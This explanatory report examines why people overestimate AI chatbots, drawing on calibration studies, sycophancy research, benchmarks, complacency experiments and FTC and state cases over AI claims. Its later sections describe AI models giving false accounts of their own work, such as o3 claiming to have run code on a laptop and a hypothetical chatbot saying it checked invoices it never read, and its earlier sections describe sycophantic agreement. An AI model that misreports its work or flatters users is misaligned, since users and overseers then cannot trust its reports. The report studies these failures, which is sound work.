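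Human ratings may also explain some of the confident wording. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after this process. The earlier versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the later ones did the reverse. When the researchers tested an open-source reward model on opening phrases, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86.

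The raters mainly disliked hedging, which favours the plain statements that readers take as confident. In the data used to train the reward model, expressions of doubt were more common in the answers that people rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%), and in direct comparisons people chose hedged text less often than either plain or confident text. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the ratings don't show that people reward boasting. Some of the dislike of hedging may have been a preference for accuracy. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, models were right in 32% of the answers that expressed doubt and 53% of those that expressed certainty, so a rater who cared only about correct answers would also reject more of the hedged ones.

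Later research also links overconfidence to the reward stage. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that training on example answers tends to keep confidence calibrated, while several methods of training on rewards make models overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another cause that would operate even without human ratings. After a model gives an answer, it produces the text most likely to follow, which is usually an argument for that answer. They have not tested this, but it would explain how a model with a confidence of 0.46 could write an explanation with no sign of doubt.

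### When the chatbot agrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can make people overestimate a model because agreement normally counts as evidence. Suppose a tenant is 70% sure that his landlord has broken the law, and asks a chatbot whether he is right. If the chatbot gets 80% of such questions right whatever the user believes, its agreement should raise his confidence to about 90%. If it instead agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong, its agreement should raise his confidence only to about 73%. He can't tell from a single reply which kind of chatbot he is using.

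He may also overestimate the chatbot. If he judges its accuracy by how often it agrees with him, a chatbot that tends to repeat his beliefs will seem very accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which sycophancy reinforces what users already think and discourages them from evaluating the answers.

Models' tendency to agree with users probably comes partly from the same training on human preferences. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm and satisfying made them more sycophantic and less accurate. But models don't simply defer to users, since in the comparison described above they assigned less confidence to the user's wrong answers than to their own.

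In an experiment by Park and colleagues, participants who missed a planted error agreed with the AI's verdict more (4.08 out of seven) than those who noticed the error (3.30). Perhaps people who liked the verdict read the reasoning less carefully, but noticing an error could equally have turned people against the verdict. Park and colleagues say their results do not show that agreement reduces attention. They also did not test sycophancy, since the AI had no information about the participant's opinion when it gave its verdict.

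### Work that looks finished

Chatbots increasingly produce whole documents, programs and interactive tools, which can look finished even when no one has checked them. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for 11 habits of effective use in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document or a piece of code. In those conversations, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (14.5 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

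People making artifacts checked less than other users did, and short conversations don't seem to be the reason. These people more often refined their work over several messages, and users who did that generally questioned Claude more.

People may check less because the work looks complete. Anthropic gives two other possible explanations. The user may be designing a web page, where there are few facts to check, or may test the result somewhere else, for example by running the code. Usage records can't show which explanation is right because people chose their own tasks. Researchers could find out with an experiment that gives people the same content in rough and polished versions. The records also don't show whether Claude's work was right, so less checking in the chat is not a measure of overreliance. The sample leaves out anyone who took the first answer and left, because it includes only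 conversations with several exchanges.

To learn about checking that its records don't capture, Anthropic later interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its courses. *How people check Claude's work* reports that 51% of them described comparing Claude's output with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. They were mostly experienced users who had volunteered to talk about their habits, so the figure is probably higher than for the general public.

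Anthropic had expected lack of time to be the main obstacle to checking Claude's work, but participants more often named a lack of expertise. Some people without a technical background had followed Claude's guidance on software projects even though they couldn't tell good code from bad. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice.

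## Judging a model by its past answers

Someone who can't tell good gardening advice from bad may trust a chatbot's advice about roses because its advice about tomatoes worked last summer. Judging by past results works fairly well when people choose plumbers and doctors. It works less well with language models, because a right answer to one question can be poor evidence about the next.

### Choosing what to ask

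People use the answers they have seen from a model to infer what else it will get right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function. In their notation, $b(x \mid x', f)$ is the probability a person assigns to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly, after seeing its answer to another question $x'$.

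The rule matters because users decide which questions a model gets. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. Let $p(x)$ be the weight of question $x$ in the test, and let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's score is then

$$\sum_{x} p(x)\,t(x, f(x))$$

Outside the test, people give a model the questions they think it can handle. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among those that people choose to ask model $f$, its performance in use is

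$$\sum_{x} h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

Unlike $p(x)$, which is the same for every model, the weights $h(x \mid f)$ depend on what people think of the model. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than its rival and still have a lower success rate in use, if people also bring it questions it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics example, which is clearer with numbers. Suppose there are 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Its user works this out, asks it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a few multivariable problems, assumes it can also do single-variable ones, and asks it all 300 questions. Model 2 would outscore Model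 1 by 67% to 33% on a fixed test of all 300 questions, but in use it answers only 67% of its user's questions correctly, compared with 100% for Model 1.

| Model | What the user believes | Questions asked | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | It can do arithmetic only (true) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model 2 | It can do all three (overestimate) | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
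| Model 2 | It can do arithmetic only (underestimate) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model 2 | It can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus (true) | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The person who overestimates Model 2 has a lower success rate than the user of Model 1 but gets twice as many right answers. Suppose a right answer is worth one dollar and a wrong one costs $c$ dollars. Model 1's user gains 100 dollars, and the person who overestimates Model 2 gains $200 - 100c$. The second user is worse off only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one is worth. That is probably false for practice problems and true for calculating the load on a bridge. The person who underestimates Model 2 has a perfect success rate but misses out on 100 right answers without noticing.

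Vafa and colleagues also prove a general version. If one model gets right everything another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, then some way of choosing questions will make the better model do worse in use. The proof doesn't show that people choose questions in that way, so the researchers collected data on what people infer.

### 18,972 judgements

Participants in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers gathered 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and literature to tracking soccer players' positions after several swaps.

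For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and put more of those in the survey. BERT did this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple rule that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People's inferences evidently follow patterns that a program can learn from the text of the questions.

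The patterns are reasonable, but models don't always fit them. Participants who saw a right answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do a line of arithmetic. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the soccer players correctly in one puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations, as BERT predicted them, with the results of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, as they might for someone who uses a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 compared with 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca 7B. For a user who wants to be 99% sure of an answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can create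 false confidence, and can do worse than smaller ones where mistakes have serious consequences.

The numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. At the 99% setting, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and the researchers scale the score so that making fewer mistakes does not improve it. The score therefore measures almost entirely how confident people were in the answers that turned out wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The difference between them is about one percentage point in a sample of 500 question pairs, so it could easily be chance. Also, a user who waited to be 99% sure would not give the model a question they rated at 60%.

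GPT-4 could answer more questions than the small models, but people seem to have been no better at predicting which ones it would get wrong. They saw only one earlier answer before each judgement, however, and people who use a model every day may predict its mistakes better.

The theory also assumes that people choose questions according to what they believe about the model, but they don't always choose so deliberately. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when they had the chance. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. Convenience and habit, then, also affect which questions people ask a model.

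### Skills that cluster in people

People learn skills in order, building one on another, so their skills tend to come in clusters. A student who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learned single-variable calculus, so an employer who tests the harder skill can safely assume the easier one. A language model doesn't have to learn in that order. How well it answers a kind of question depends on how much similar material was in its training data, and sometimes on small details of wording. Researchers call the resulting mixture of strengths and weaknesses a jagged frontier.

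An older experiment suggests that people expect a model to be even more uniform than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

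Without that feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. With feedback, they adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and then mostly stopped. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate human. They also expected the AI's scores on the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When a weak AI did worse than they had predicted, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including two they had already underestimated.

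Kelly, Kumar and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It leads people to overrate a system where it is weakest and underrate it where it is strongest. The experiment can't show that AI is more uneven than people, because the researchers picked a different language model for each subject so that the "AI system" would match the human scores. But since the AI system and the human had almost the same strengths and weaknesses, the difference in what people expected must have come from the label. The models were early, and people took part in January 2023, when few had used a chatbot for long.

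Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) still cite the bias in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, a study of 20 people who used Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser, along with a tendency to make all-or-nothing judgements about whether a language model can do something. Their interviews suggest why experience may not correct such beliefs. Participants often blamed themselves for not writing a better request when Copilot failed to find what they wanted. A user who explains every failure this way can see many of them without thinking less of the system.

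Many participants also believed that the same question would get the same answer on another day if Copilot's sources had not changed. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, even when nothing else has changed.

People also seem to expect a model to make the decisions they would make. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This mistake concerns the model's preferences rather than its accuracy, but it could do similar damage if someone let a model act for them.

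### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that users of the models of 2020 to 2023 could not avoid errors by asking only easy questions. They tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and used human judgements to estimate how hard each question was. The models got more of the easy questions right, but they still made mistakes at even the lowest levels of difficulty, except for GPT-4 on easy science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

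Addition shows how improvements in a model can lead people to overestimate it. Early models failed at sums such as 20 + 183, so people didn't use them for sums. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people reason to start using them as calculators, but such a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed at "3913 + 92 =". The older models also often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while the newer ones tended to give plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers to difficult questions frequently missed the errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar examples from models released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though anecdotes can't show how common such failures were.

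Current models are far better, and the question is now more about consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, which is the kind of score developers usually advertise. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. By that standard, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the worst of the 18 scored 18.6%.

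Some drop is inevitable, since one wrong answer in 16 tries counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have led to a score of about 70% on the stricter test. It scored much higher because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. A user who checked one of those answers by asking again would usually get another wrong answer. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always got wrong and half from questions they sometimes got right.

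These results show that even users who generalise cautiously from past answers can be misled. In most groups where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it had trouble with exactly one variant and got the other three right on all six tries. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A user who had tried the other three would have had good reason to trust the model with that one too.

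Users also could not predict which questions a model would get right from what they found easy themselves. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics, logic and language, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had found the opposite tendency when they compared easy and hard questions within one kind of task, rather than across different kinds.

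The test makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and it gives models no tools such as a search engine or a way to run code. People make mistakes too. Without tools, they got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores. Nobody tested them on repeated attempts or on the variants.

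### Checking less as mistakes become rarer

Past answers also influence how carefully people check new ones. Suppose an office uses a model to draft 1,000 invoices a month, and 10% of the drafts contain an error. The staff expect errors and catch 80% of them, so 20 bad invoices go out. The office then switches to a model that makes errors in only 3% of drafts. The staff go for days without finding anything, start to skim, and catch only 20% of the errors. Now 24 bad invoices go out, even though the new model is much more accurate.

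If a model's error rate is $e$ and people catch a share $c$ of the errors, the rate that gets through is $e(1-c)$. With the better model, the office sends out fewer bad invoices than at the start as long as its staff catch more than a third of the errors. If a later model makes errors in only 1% of drafts, this is true even if nobody checks. Less checking can therefore cancel out a small improvement in the model, but not a large enough one. Some reduction in checking is also sensible, because each check finds less as errors become rarer.

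Automation researchers call the decline in checking "complacency". According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), studies show that people who monitor highly reliable systems check less as the failure rate drops. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and that training does little to prevent it. It also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's point from the 1980s that the more reliable a system is, the less practice people have when they need to step in.

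Most of that research concerned people watching machines such as autopilots. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. Each participant completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

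Participants caught 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who had just seen a visible failure by the agent caught half of the silent defects in the next task. If one correct task came in between, they caught one in 11.

This could mean that a single success is enough to reassure people, but the evidence is weak. The 11 tasks came from six people. And when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants caught 39% of the silent defects, so it's hard to see why people would catch only 9% after a warning followed by one success. The experiment also doesn't show what happens as errors become rare, because two-thirds of the agent's work was defective.

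In interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 other people described the longer process. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Feedback may help too. After participants in the experiment saw how their first three programs had actually performed, the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the rise.

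### Whether better models end the problem

People who expect progress to solve the problem can point to Model 2. If its developer teaches it single-variable calculus, all 300 answers will be right, and the user's mistaken belief will become true without anyone having to learn about the model's limits. Something like this has happened with addition, and it may be happening with consistency too. On the strict 16-try score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 50% and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 74%. At least one model had failed each question in the spring or summer of 2026, but by November the best model got more than 90% of the groups right every time.

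Others doubt that users can rely on this. Wout Schellaert, who worked on the 2024 study of larger models, argued in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision would not solve the problem, because people rely on models too much and can't recognise wrong results. Schellaert called for a fundamental change in how developers design AI, especially for high-risk uses. On this view, a model whose errors are predictable may be safer than one that makes fewer errors but makes them unpredictably.

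People also give a model longer and more serious work as it improves, rather than asking the same 300 questions. Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so they should succeed more often than that.

Users can also be wrong about agents in new ways. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in a call for papers on *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "ignore" list. That list only tells another program which files to leave out of the project's recorded history. If the agent reads those files, it may send passwords to an outside company. A more accurate model would not prevent this, because the programmer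 is wrong about what the agent can access.

For any fixed set of tasks, better models should reduce the harm from overestimation and eventually remove most of it. But whether the total harm falls depends on how quickly people move on to tasks the models still fail at and how much they keep checking the models' answers, neither of which can be inferred from a model's accuracy.

Progress can also leave people with too low an opinion of AI. Someone who saw a chatbot fail at a simple sum in 2023 and decided that chatbots can't do mathematics is now badly out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on all 16 tries. Early failures seem to have a lasting effect on people's opinions. Seymour and colleagues cite research in which people who met a system's weaknesses first went on to underestimate it. In the data from Vafa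 and colleagues, wrong answers also changed people's minds more often than right ones did, which resembles algorithm aversion. Their model of human inference predicted a change of belief after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls the public version of this error underclaiming. Critics focus on questions designed to make models fail, which can overshadow acceptable results in more typical use, and people then miss chances to use the technology well. *Humanity's First Exam* could easily encourage this focus, since its designers chose questions partly for how absurd a failure would look.

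These studies show how users can come to underestimate AI, but none measured how many people now underestimate current models. Many probably do, because models have changed faster than most people test them. The same person can easily underestimate a model at one task and overestimate it at another. They might never think to ask it to check a proof, which it could well do correctly, but accept its count of the mugs in a photograph without checking.

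## What sellers and models say the system can do

Most people form expectations of a chatbot from product names, advertisements and news of test scores before they see its first answer. Once they start a conversation, the chatbot may also describe its own abilities. Believing any of these claims can lead someone to overestimate the product, even if they judge every answer correctly.

### Two claims that a regulator checked

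The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against companies that deceive consumers, and two of its cases concern claims about what an AI product could do.

DoNotPay advertised its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the service was not an adequate substitute for a human lawyer's expertise. According to the FTC's (2025) summary of the complaint, DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" matched a human lawyer's advice and drafting, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support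 the claim. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The FTC mainly argued that the company had no evidence for its claim. That doesn't establish how often the service was wrong, so customers may have overestimated it by a lot or a little. But the name "robot lawyer" encourages overestimation because people expect related skills to come together. A customer who hears "lawyer" may expect the program to notice a deadline or ask about a fact she left out, as well as fill in a form.

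Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. When the FTC announced its case in April 2025, it said independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that this was because the model behind the tool had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing text. A detector could be 98% accurate on student essays and still be nearly useless to these customers.

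If a marketing manager runs 200 articles through the detector, she should expect four wrong results at 98% accuracy and 94 at 53%. She is unlikely to notice the difference by using the product, because she bought it for judgments she couldn't make herself.

An FTC official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss", but whether that is true depends on what the 53% figure measures. The announcement describes it as the accuracy on general-purpose content, while the longer analysis describes it as the accuracy on non-academic text that was AI-generated. If the analysis is right, we would also need to know how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated. A detector that caught 53 of 100 AI-written articles and never flagged a human one would be right 76.5% of the time on an even mix, which is much better than a coin toss but still far below 98%.

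The commissioners approved the final order 3–0. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives the date as 28 August 2025. The FTC says Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports for four years. The announced terms do not include a payment. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether their claims were deceptive.

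A chatbot's test scores need the same sort of conditions as claims about Workado's detector. A buyer needs to know what kinds of questions the test included, whether the model had tools such as a search engine, and how many attempts each score allowed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, the best models scored much higher on a single try than when they had to be right every time, and an advertisement could truthfully cite either score.

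### Selling a product that does nearly everything

No single accuracy figure covers a general chatbot, so advertisers tend to show people using it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly over such advertisements. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes one campaign in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm by making planting maps, diagnosing crop problems and keeping records, and another in which it helps a family tamale business with code, prices, mechanical faults and staff problems. Florida alleges that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as capable of nearly anything and that the advertisements do not disclose that it can make mistakes.

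Such an advertisement can be accurate about what ChatGPT can do and still mislead people about how often it succeeds. If a chatbot diagnoses a crop disease correctly 60% of the time, a film crew that records three attempts has a 94% chance of recording at least one success. Even a crew that recorded only one attempt would probably not broadcast a failure.

Florida also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who promoted GPT-5 in 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The description may fit the best current models in mathematics. But it could mislead a farmer who sends in a photograph of a sick plant, because most of the models' mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading pictures.

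Some of Florida's evidence has a problem similar to Workado's. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites an October 2025 study in which about 45% of answers to questions about world events contained errors. That figure covers several companies' chatbots and predates GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026, so it isn't an error rate for the product Floridians were using when the state sued.

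Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about harmful products. They also allege that it falsely described ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable".

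*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over alleged harms that include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide. The states argue that OpenAI gave a false impression of safety through, among other things, its original non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it.

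OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. The company added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That figure doesn't rebut the allegation, since a teenager can get dangerous advice while looking for information.

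Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California then sued OpenAI in November over what it calls deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The states have yet to prove any of these allegations.

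The allegation about "trustworthy and reliable" directly concerns overestimation. The safety allegations partly concern it too, but the person who overestimates ChatGPT may not be the one who uses it. For example, a father may let his daughter use it alone because he believes it will never discuss methods of self-harm. If he has overestimated its reliability, she is in danger even if she has not overestimated it herself.

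### Changing only the description

Even if a system's advertisement was misleading, an injured customer may have overestimated the system because of a friend's recommendation or a month of good answers. Researchers can test the effect of a description by giving people the same system and describing it differently beforehand.

A 2023 study by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, cited in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), found that people's prior beliefs about an AI companion could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The study used a chatbot from before the current generation, and it examined how people judged the chatbot, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

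Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested a much simpler product, an ordinary computer mouse. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what that AI does. They had 28 students click on targets with the mouse in three rounds. In one round, they told the students that the mouse had no AI support. In another, they said that predictive AI would correct shaky movements and speed up long ones. In the third, they said that AI would adjust the cursor using signals from a sensor under the student's left hand, but the sensor measured nothing. They staged a small connection error to make the story convincing, and none of the students suspected a trick.

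Before each round, the students predicted how well they would do compared with the other rounds, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). Their predictions averaged 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each supposed AI version. Much of this difference was a reasonable response to what the researchers said, because someone who hears that a mouse corrects shaky movements, and has no reason to doubt it, should expect to do better with it. Customers who read a false advertisement are in the same position.

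The students' actual speed and accuracy were almost the same in all three rounds. Their ratings of workload and usability after each round did not clearly differ either, although in interviews many described the mouse with predictive AI as smoother or faster. By then they had made 225 clicks in each round and had seen the result of every one. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so their false expectations might last longer, though the experiment can't show whether they do.

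Earlier findings are mixed on how much a label changes behaviour. Von Felten and colleagues cite Langer and colleagues, who found that people thought a system was more complex and competent when it was labelled "AI" rather than "computer", though in some settings the "AI" label made it seem less fair and less trustworthy. They also cite Leffrang and Mueller, who found that calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not how much of its advice they took. But one study cited in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* found that people took more risks when they expected a technology to improve their thinking.

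Subjective judgements may be easier to change. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players had a better experience of a video game when they expected it to contain an adaptive AI, even though it did not. Someone who judges a chatbot's legal advice by how helpful it feels could similarly overrate the advice because they expect it to be good.

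The content of a claim seems to matter more than human-like wording. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human-like terms and some in plainer ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions, although results varied with the type of product. Replacing "understands your contract" with "processes your contract" might therefore change little, but removing an unsupported accuracy figure would take away a reason to expect good results.

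Expectations may also be hard to lower once people associate AI with good performance. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment in which negative descriptions of a fake AI system did not lower people's expectations of it. If the same is true of chatbots, adding a sentence about mistakes to an advertisement may not cancel the impression the rest of the ad creates.

None of these experiments tested the advertisements in the state lawsuits or measured how often people accept a current chatbot's wrong answers after reading its seller's claims. They give fairly good evidence that a description can raise expectations before use, but much weaker evidence that it causes overreliance.

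### When the chatbot describes itself

A chatbot can also make false claims about itself that its seller may never have approved. It may claim a qualification. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy includes a hypothetical example of a program that calls itself a therapist. A chatbot may also offer to do something it can't do, or report work it hasn't done.

Suppose a bakery owner asks a chatbot to compare 40 supplier invoices with her bank statement. It replies that it has checked all 40 and found two errors, and offers to remind her on Friday to pay a tax bill. But it read only the first 25 invoices, and this product can't send reminders. The two errors are real, and it said nothing false about tax, but she still pays the bill late and misses any mistakes in the last 15 invoices.

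The false report is particularly harmful because it replaces a check she might have made. If the chatbot had only listed the two errors, she might have looked through a few more invoices herself. A programmer who reads "all tests pass" has a similar reason not to run the tests.

A language model has limited information about its own abilities because it learns about itself mostly from text. Nearly all of that text was written before the model existed and describes people and older programs. Developers can add facts about the model through later training or hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. But its abilities also depend on the product around it, so the same model may be able to send email in one app and not in another. Without instructions about this, it is likely to answer questions about its abilities as a typical assistant would.

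A model's internal confidence is a fairly good guide to whether it has answered a trivia question correctly, but that confidence doesn't help determine whether an app can send a reminder on Friday.

Reports of finished work can also be wrong because the model predicts their wording rather than copying it from a log. When a model runs a program, the software around it returns the result as text, and the model then predicts what comes next, including statements such as "I ran the code." In the training text, that sentence often comes just before a result, because people who write it have usually run the code. The model can produce the same sentence when nothing has run. Some products also remove the model's earlier reasoning from later turns, so if a user asks how it reached a number, it may invent a plausible method.

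### False reports of work

In a well-known example, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce documented cases in which OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, claimed to have done things it could not have done. TechSpot reported that in one case o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer, although it had no laptop.

A user could easily believe a plainer version of the claim, because o3 sometimes does run code. In its o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) describes the model as using the programming language Python and searching the web while it reasons. So "I ran this in Python" may be true in one conversation and false in the next, and the user can't tell which from the wording. A programmer who has seen o3 run code ten times has good evidence that it can, but not that it did so the eleventh time.

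Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at Transluce, suggested that the reinforcement learning used for OpenAI's o-series models may amplify problems that later stages of training had previously reduced. This is plausible. If training rewards convincing answers and nobody checks whether the model did what it reported, false reports go unpenalized and may make answers more convincing. Transluce's examples, which TechSpot presents as support for the hypothesis, show that o3 made false reports. They can't show which stage of training was responsible, and they don't show how often o3 made such reports in ordinary use.

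OpenAI later tested whether a model could report its own failures. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the company explains that a model sometimes takes an unintended shortcut and still produces an output that looks correct. It trained a version of GPT-5 to disclose such shortcuts and other broken instructions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results from five tests of confabulation:

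| | Model reported a confabulation | Model did not report one |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a confabulation | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not contain one | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to only 95.3%, so figures calculated from them are approximate. Depending on where the missing cases belong, the model reported 84% to 94% of its confabulations. At least a fifth of its reports were false alarms. More than 40% of all its answers contained a confabulation, compared with 6% to 15% of the answers where it reported none. A user who saw these reports would know much better which answers to check.

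The tests were designed to measure confabulation, so the 40% rate doesn't apply to everyday questions. The results also don't describe the ordinary GPT-5, which lacked this training, or the models that have replaced it. They suggest that false self-reports aren't caused only by a lack of information, because the model could often identify a confabulation in an answer it had just given. But a model won't report a mistake that it has no sign of having made. If it has learned a wrong drug dose from its training text, it may give that dose and then report that nothing went wrong.

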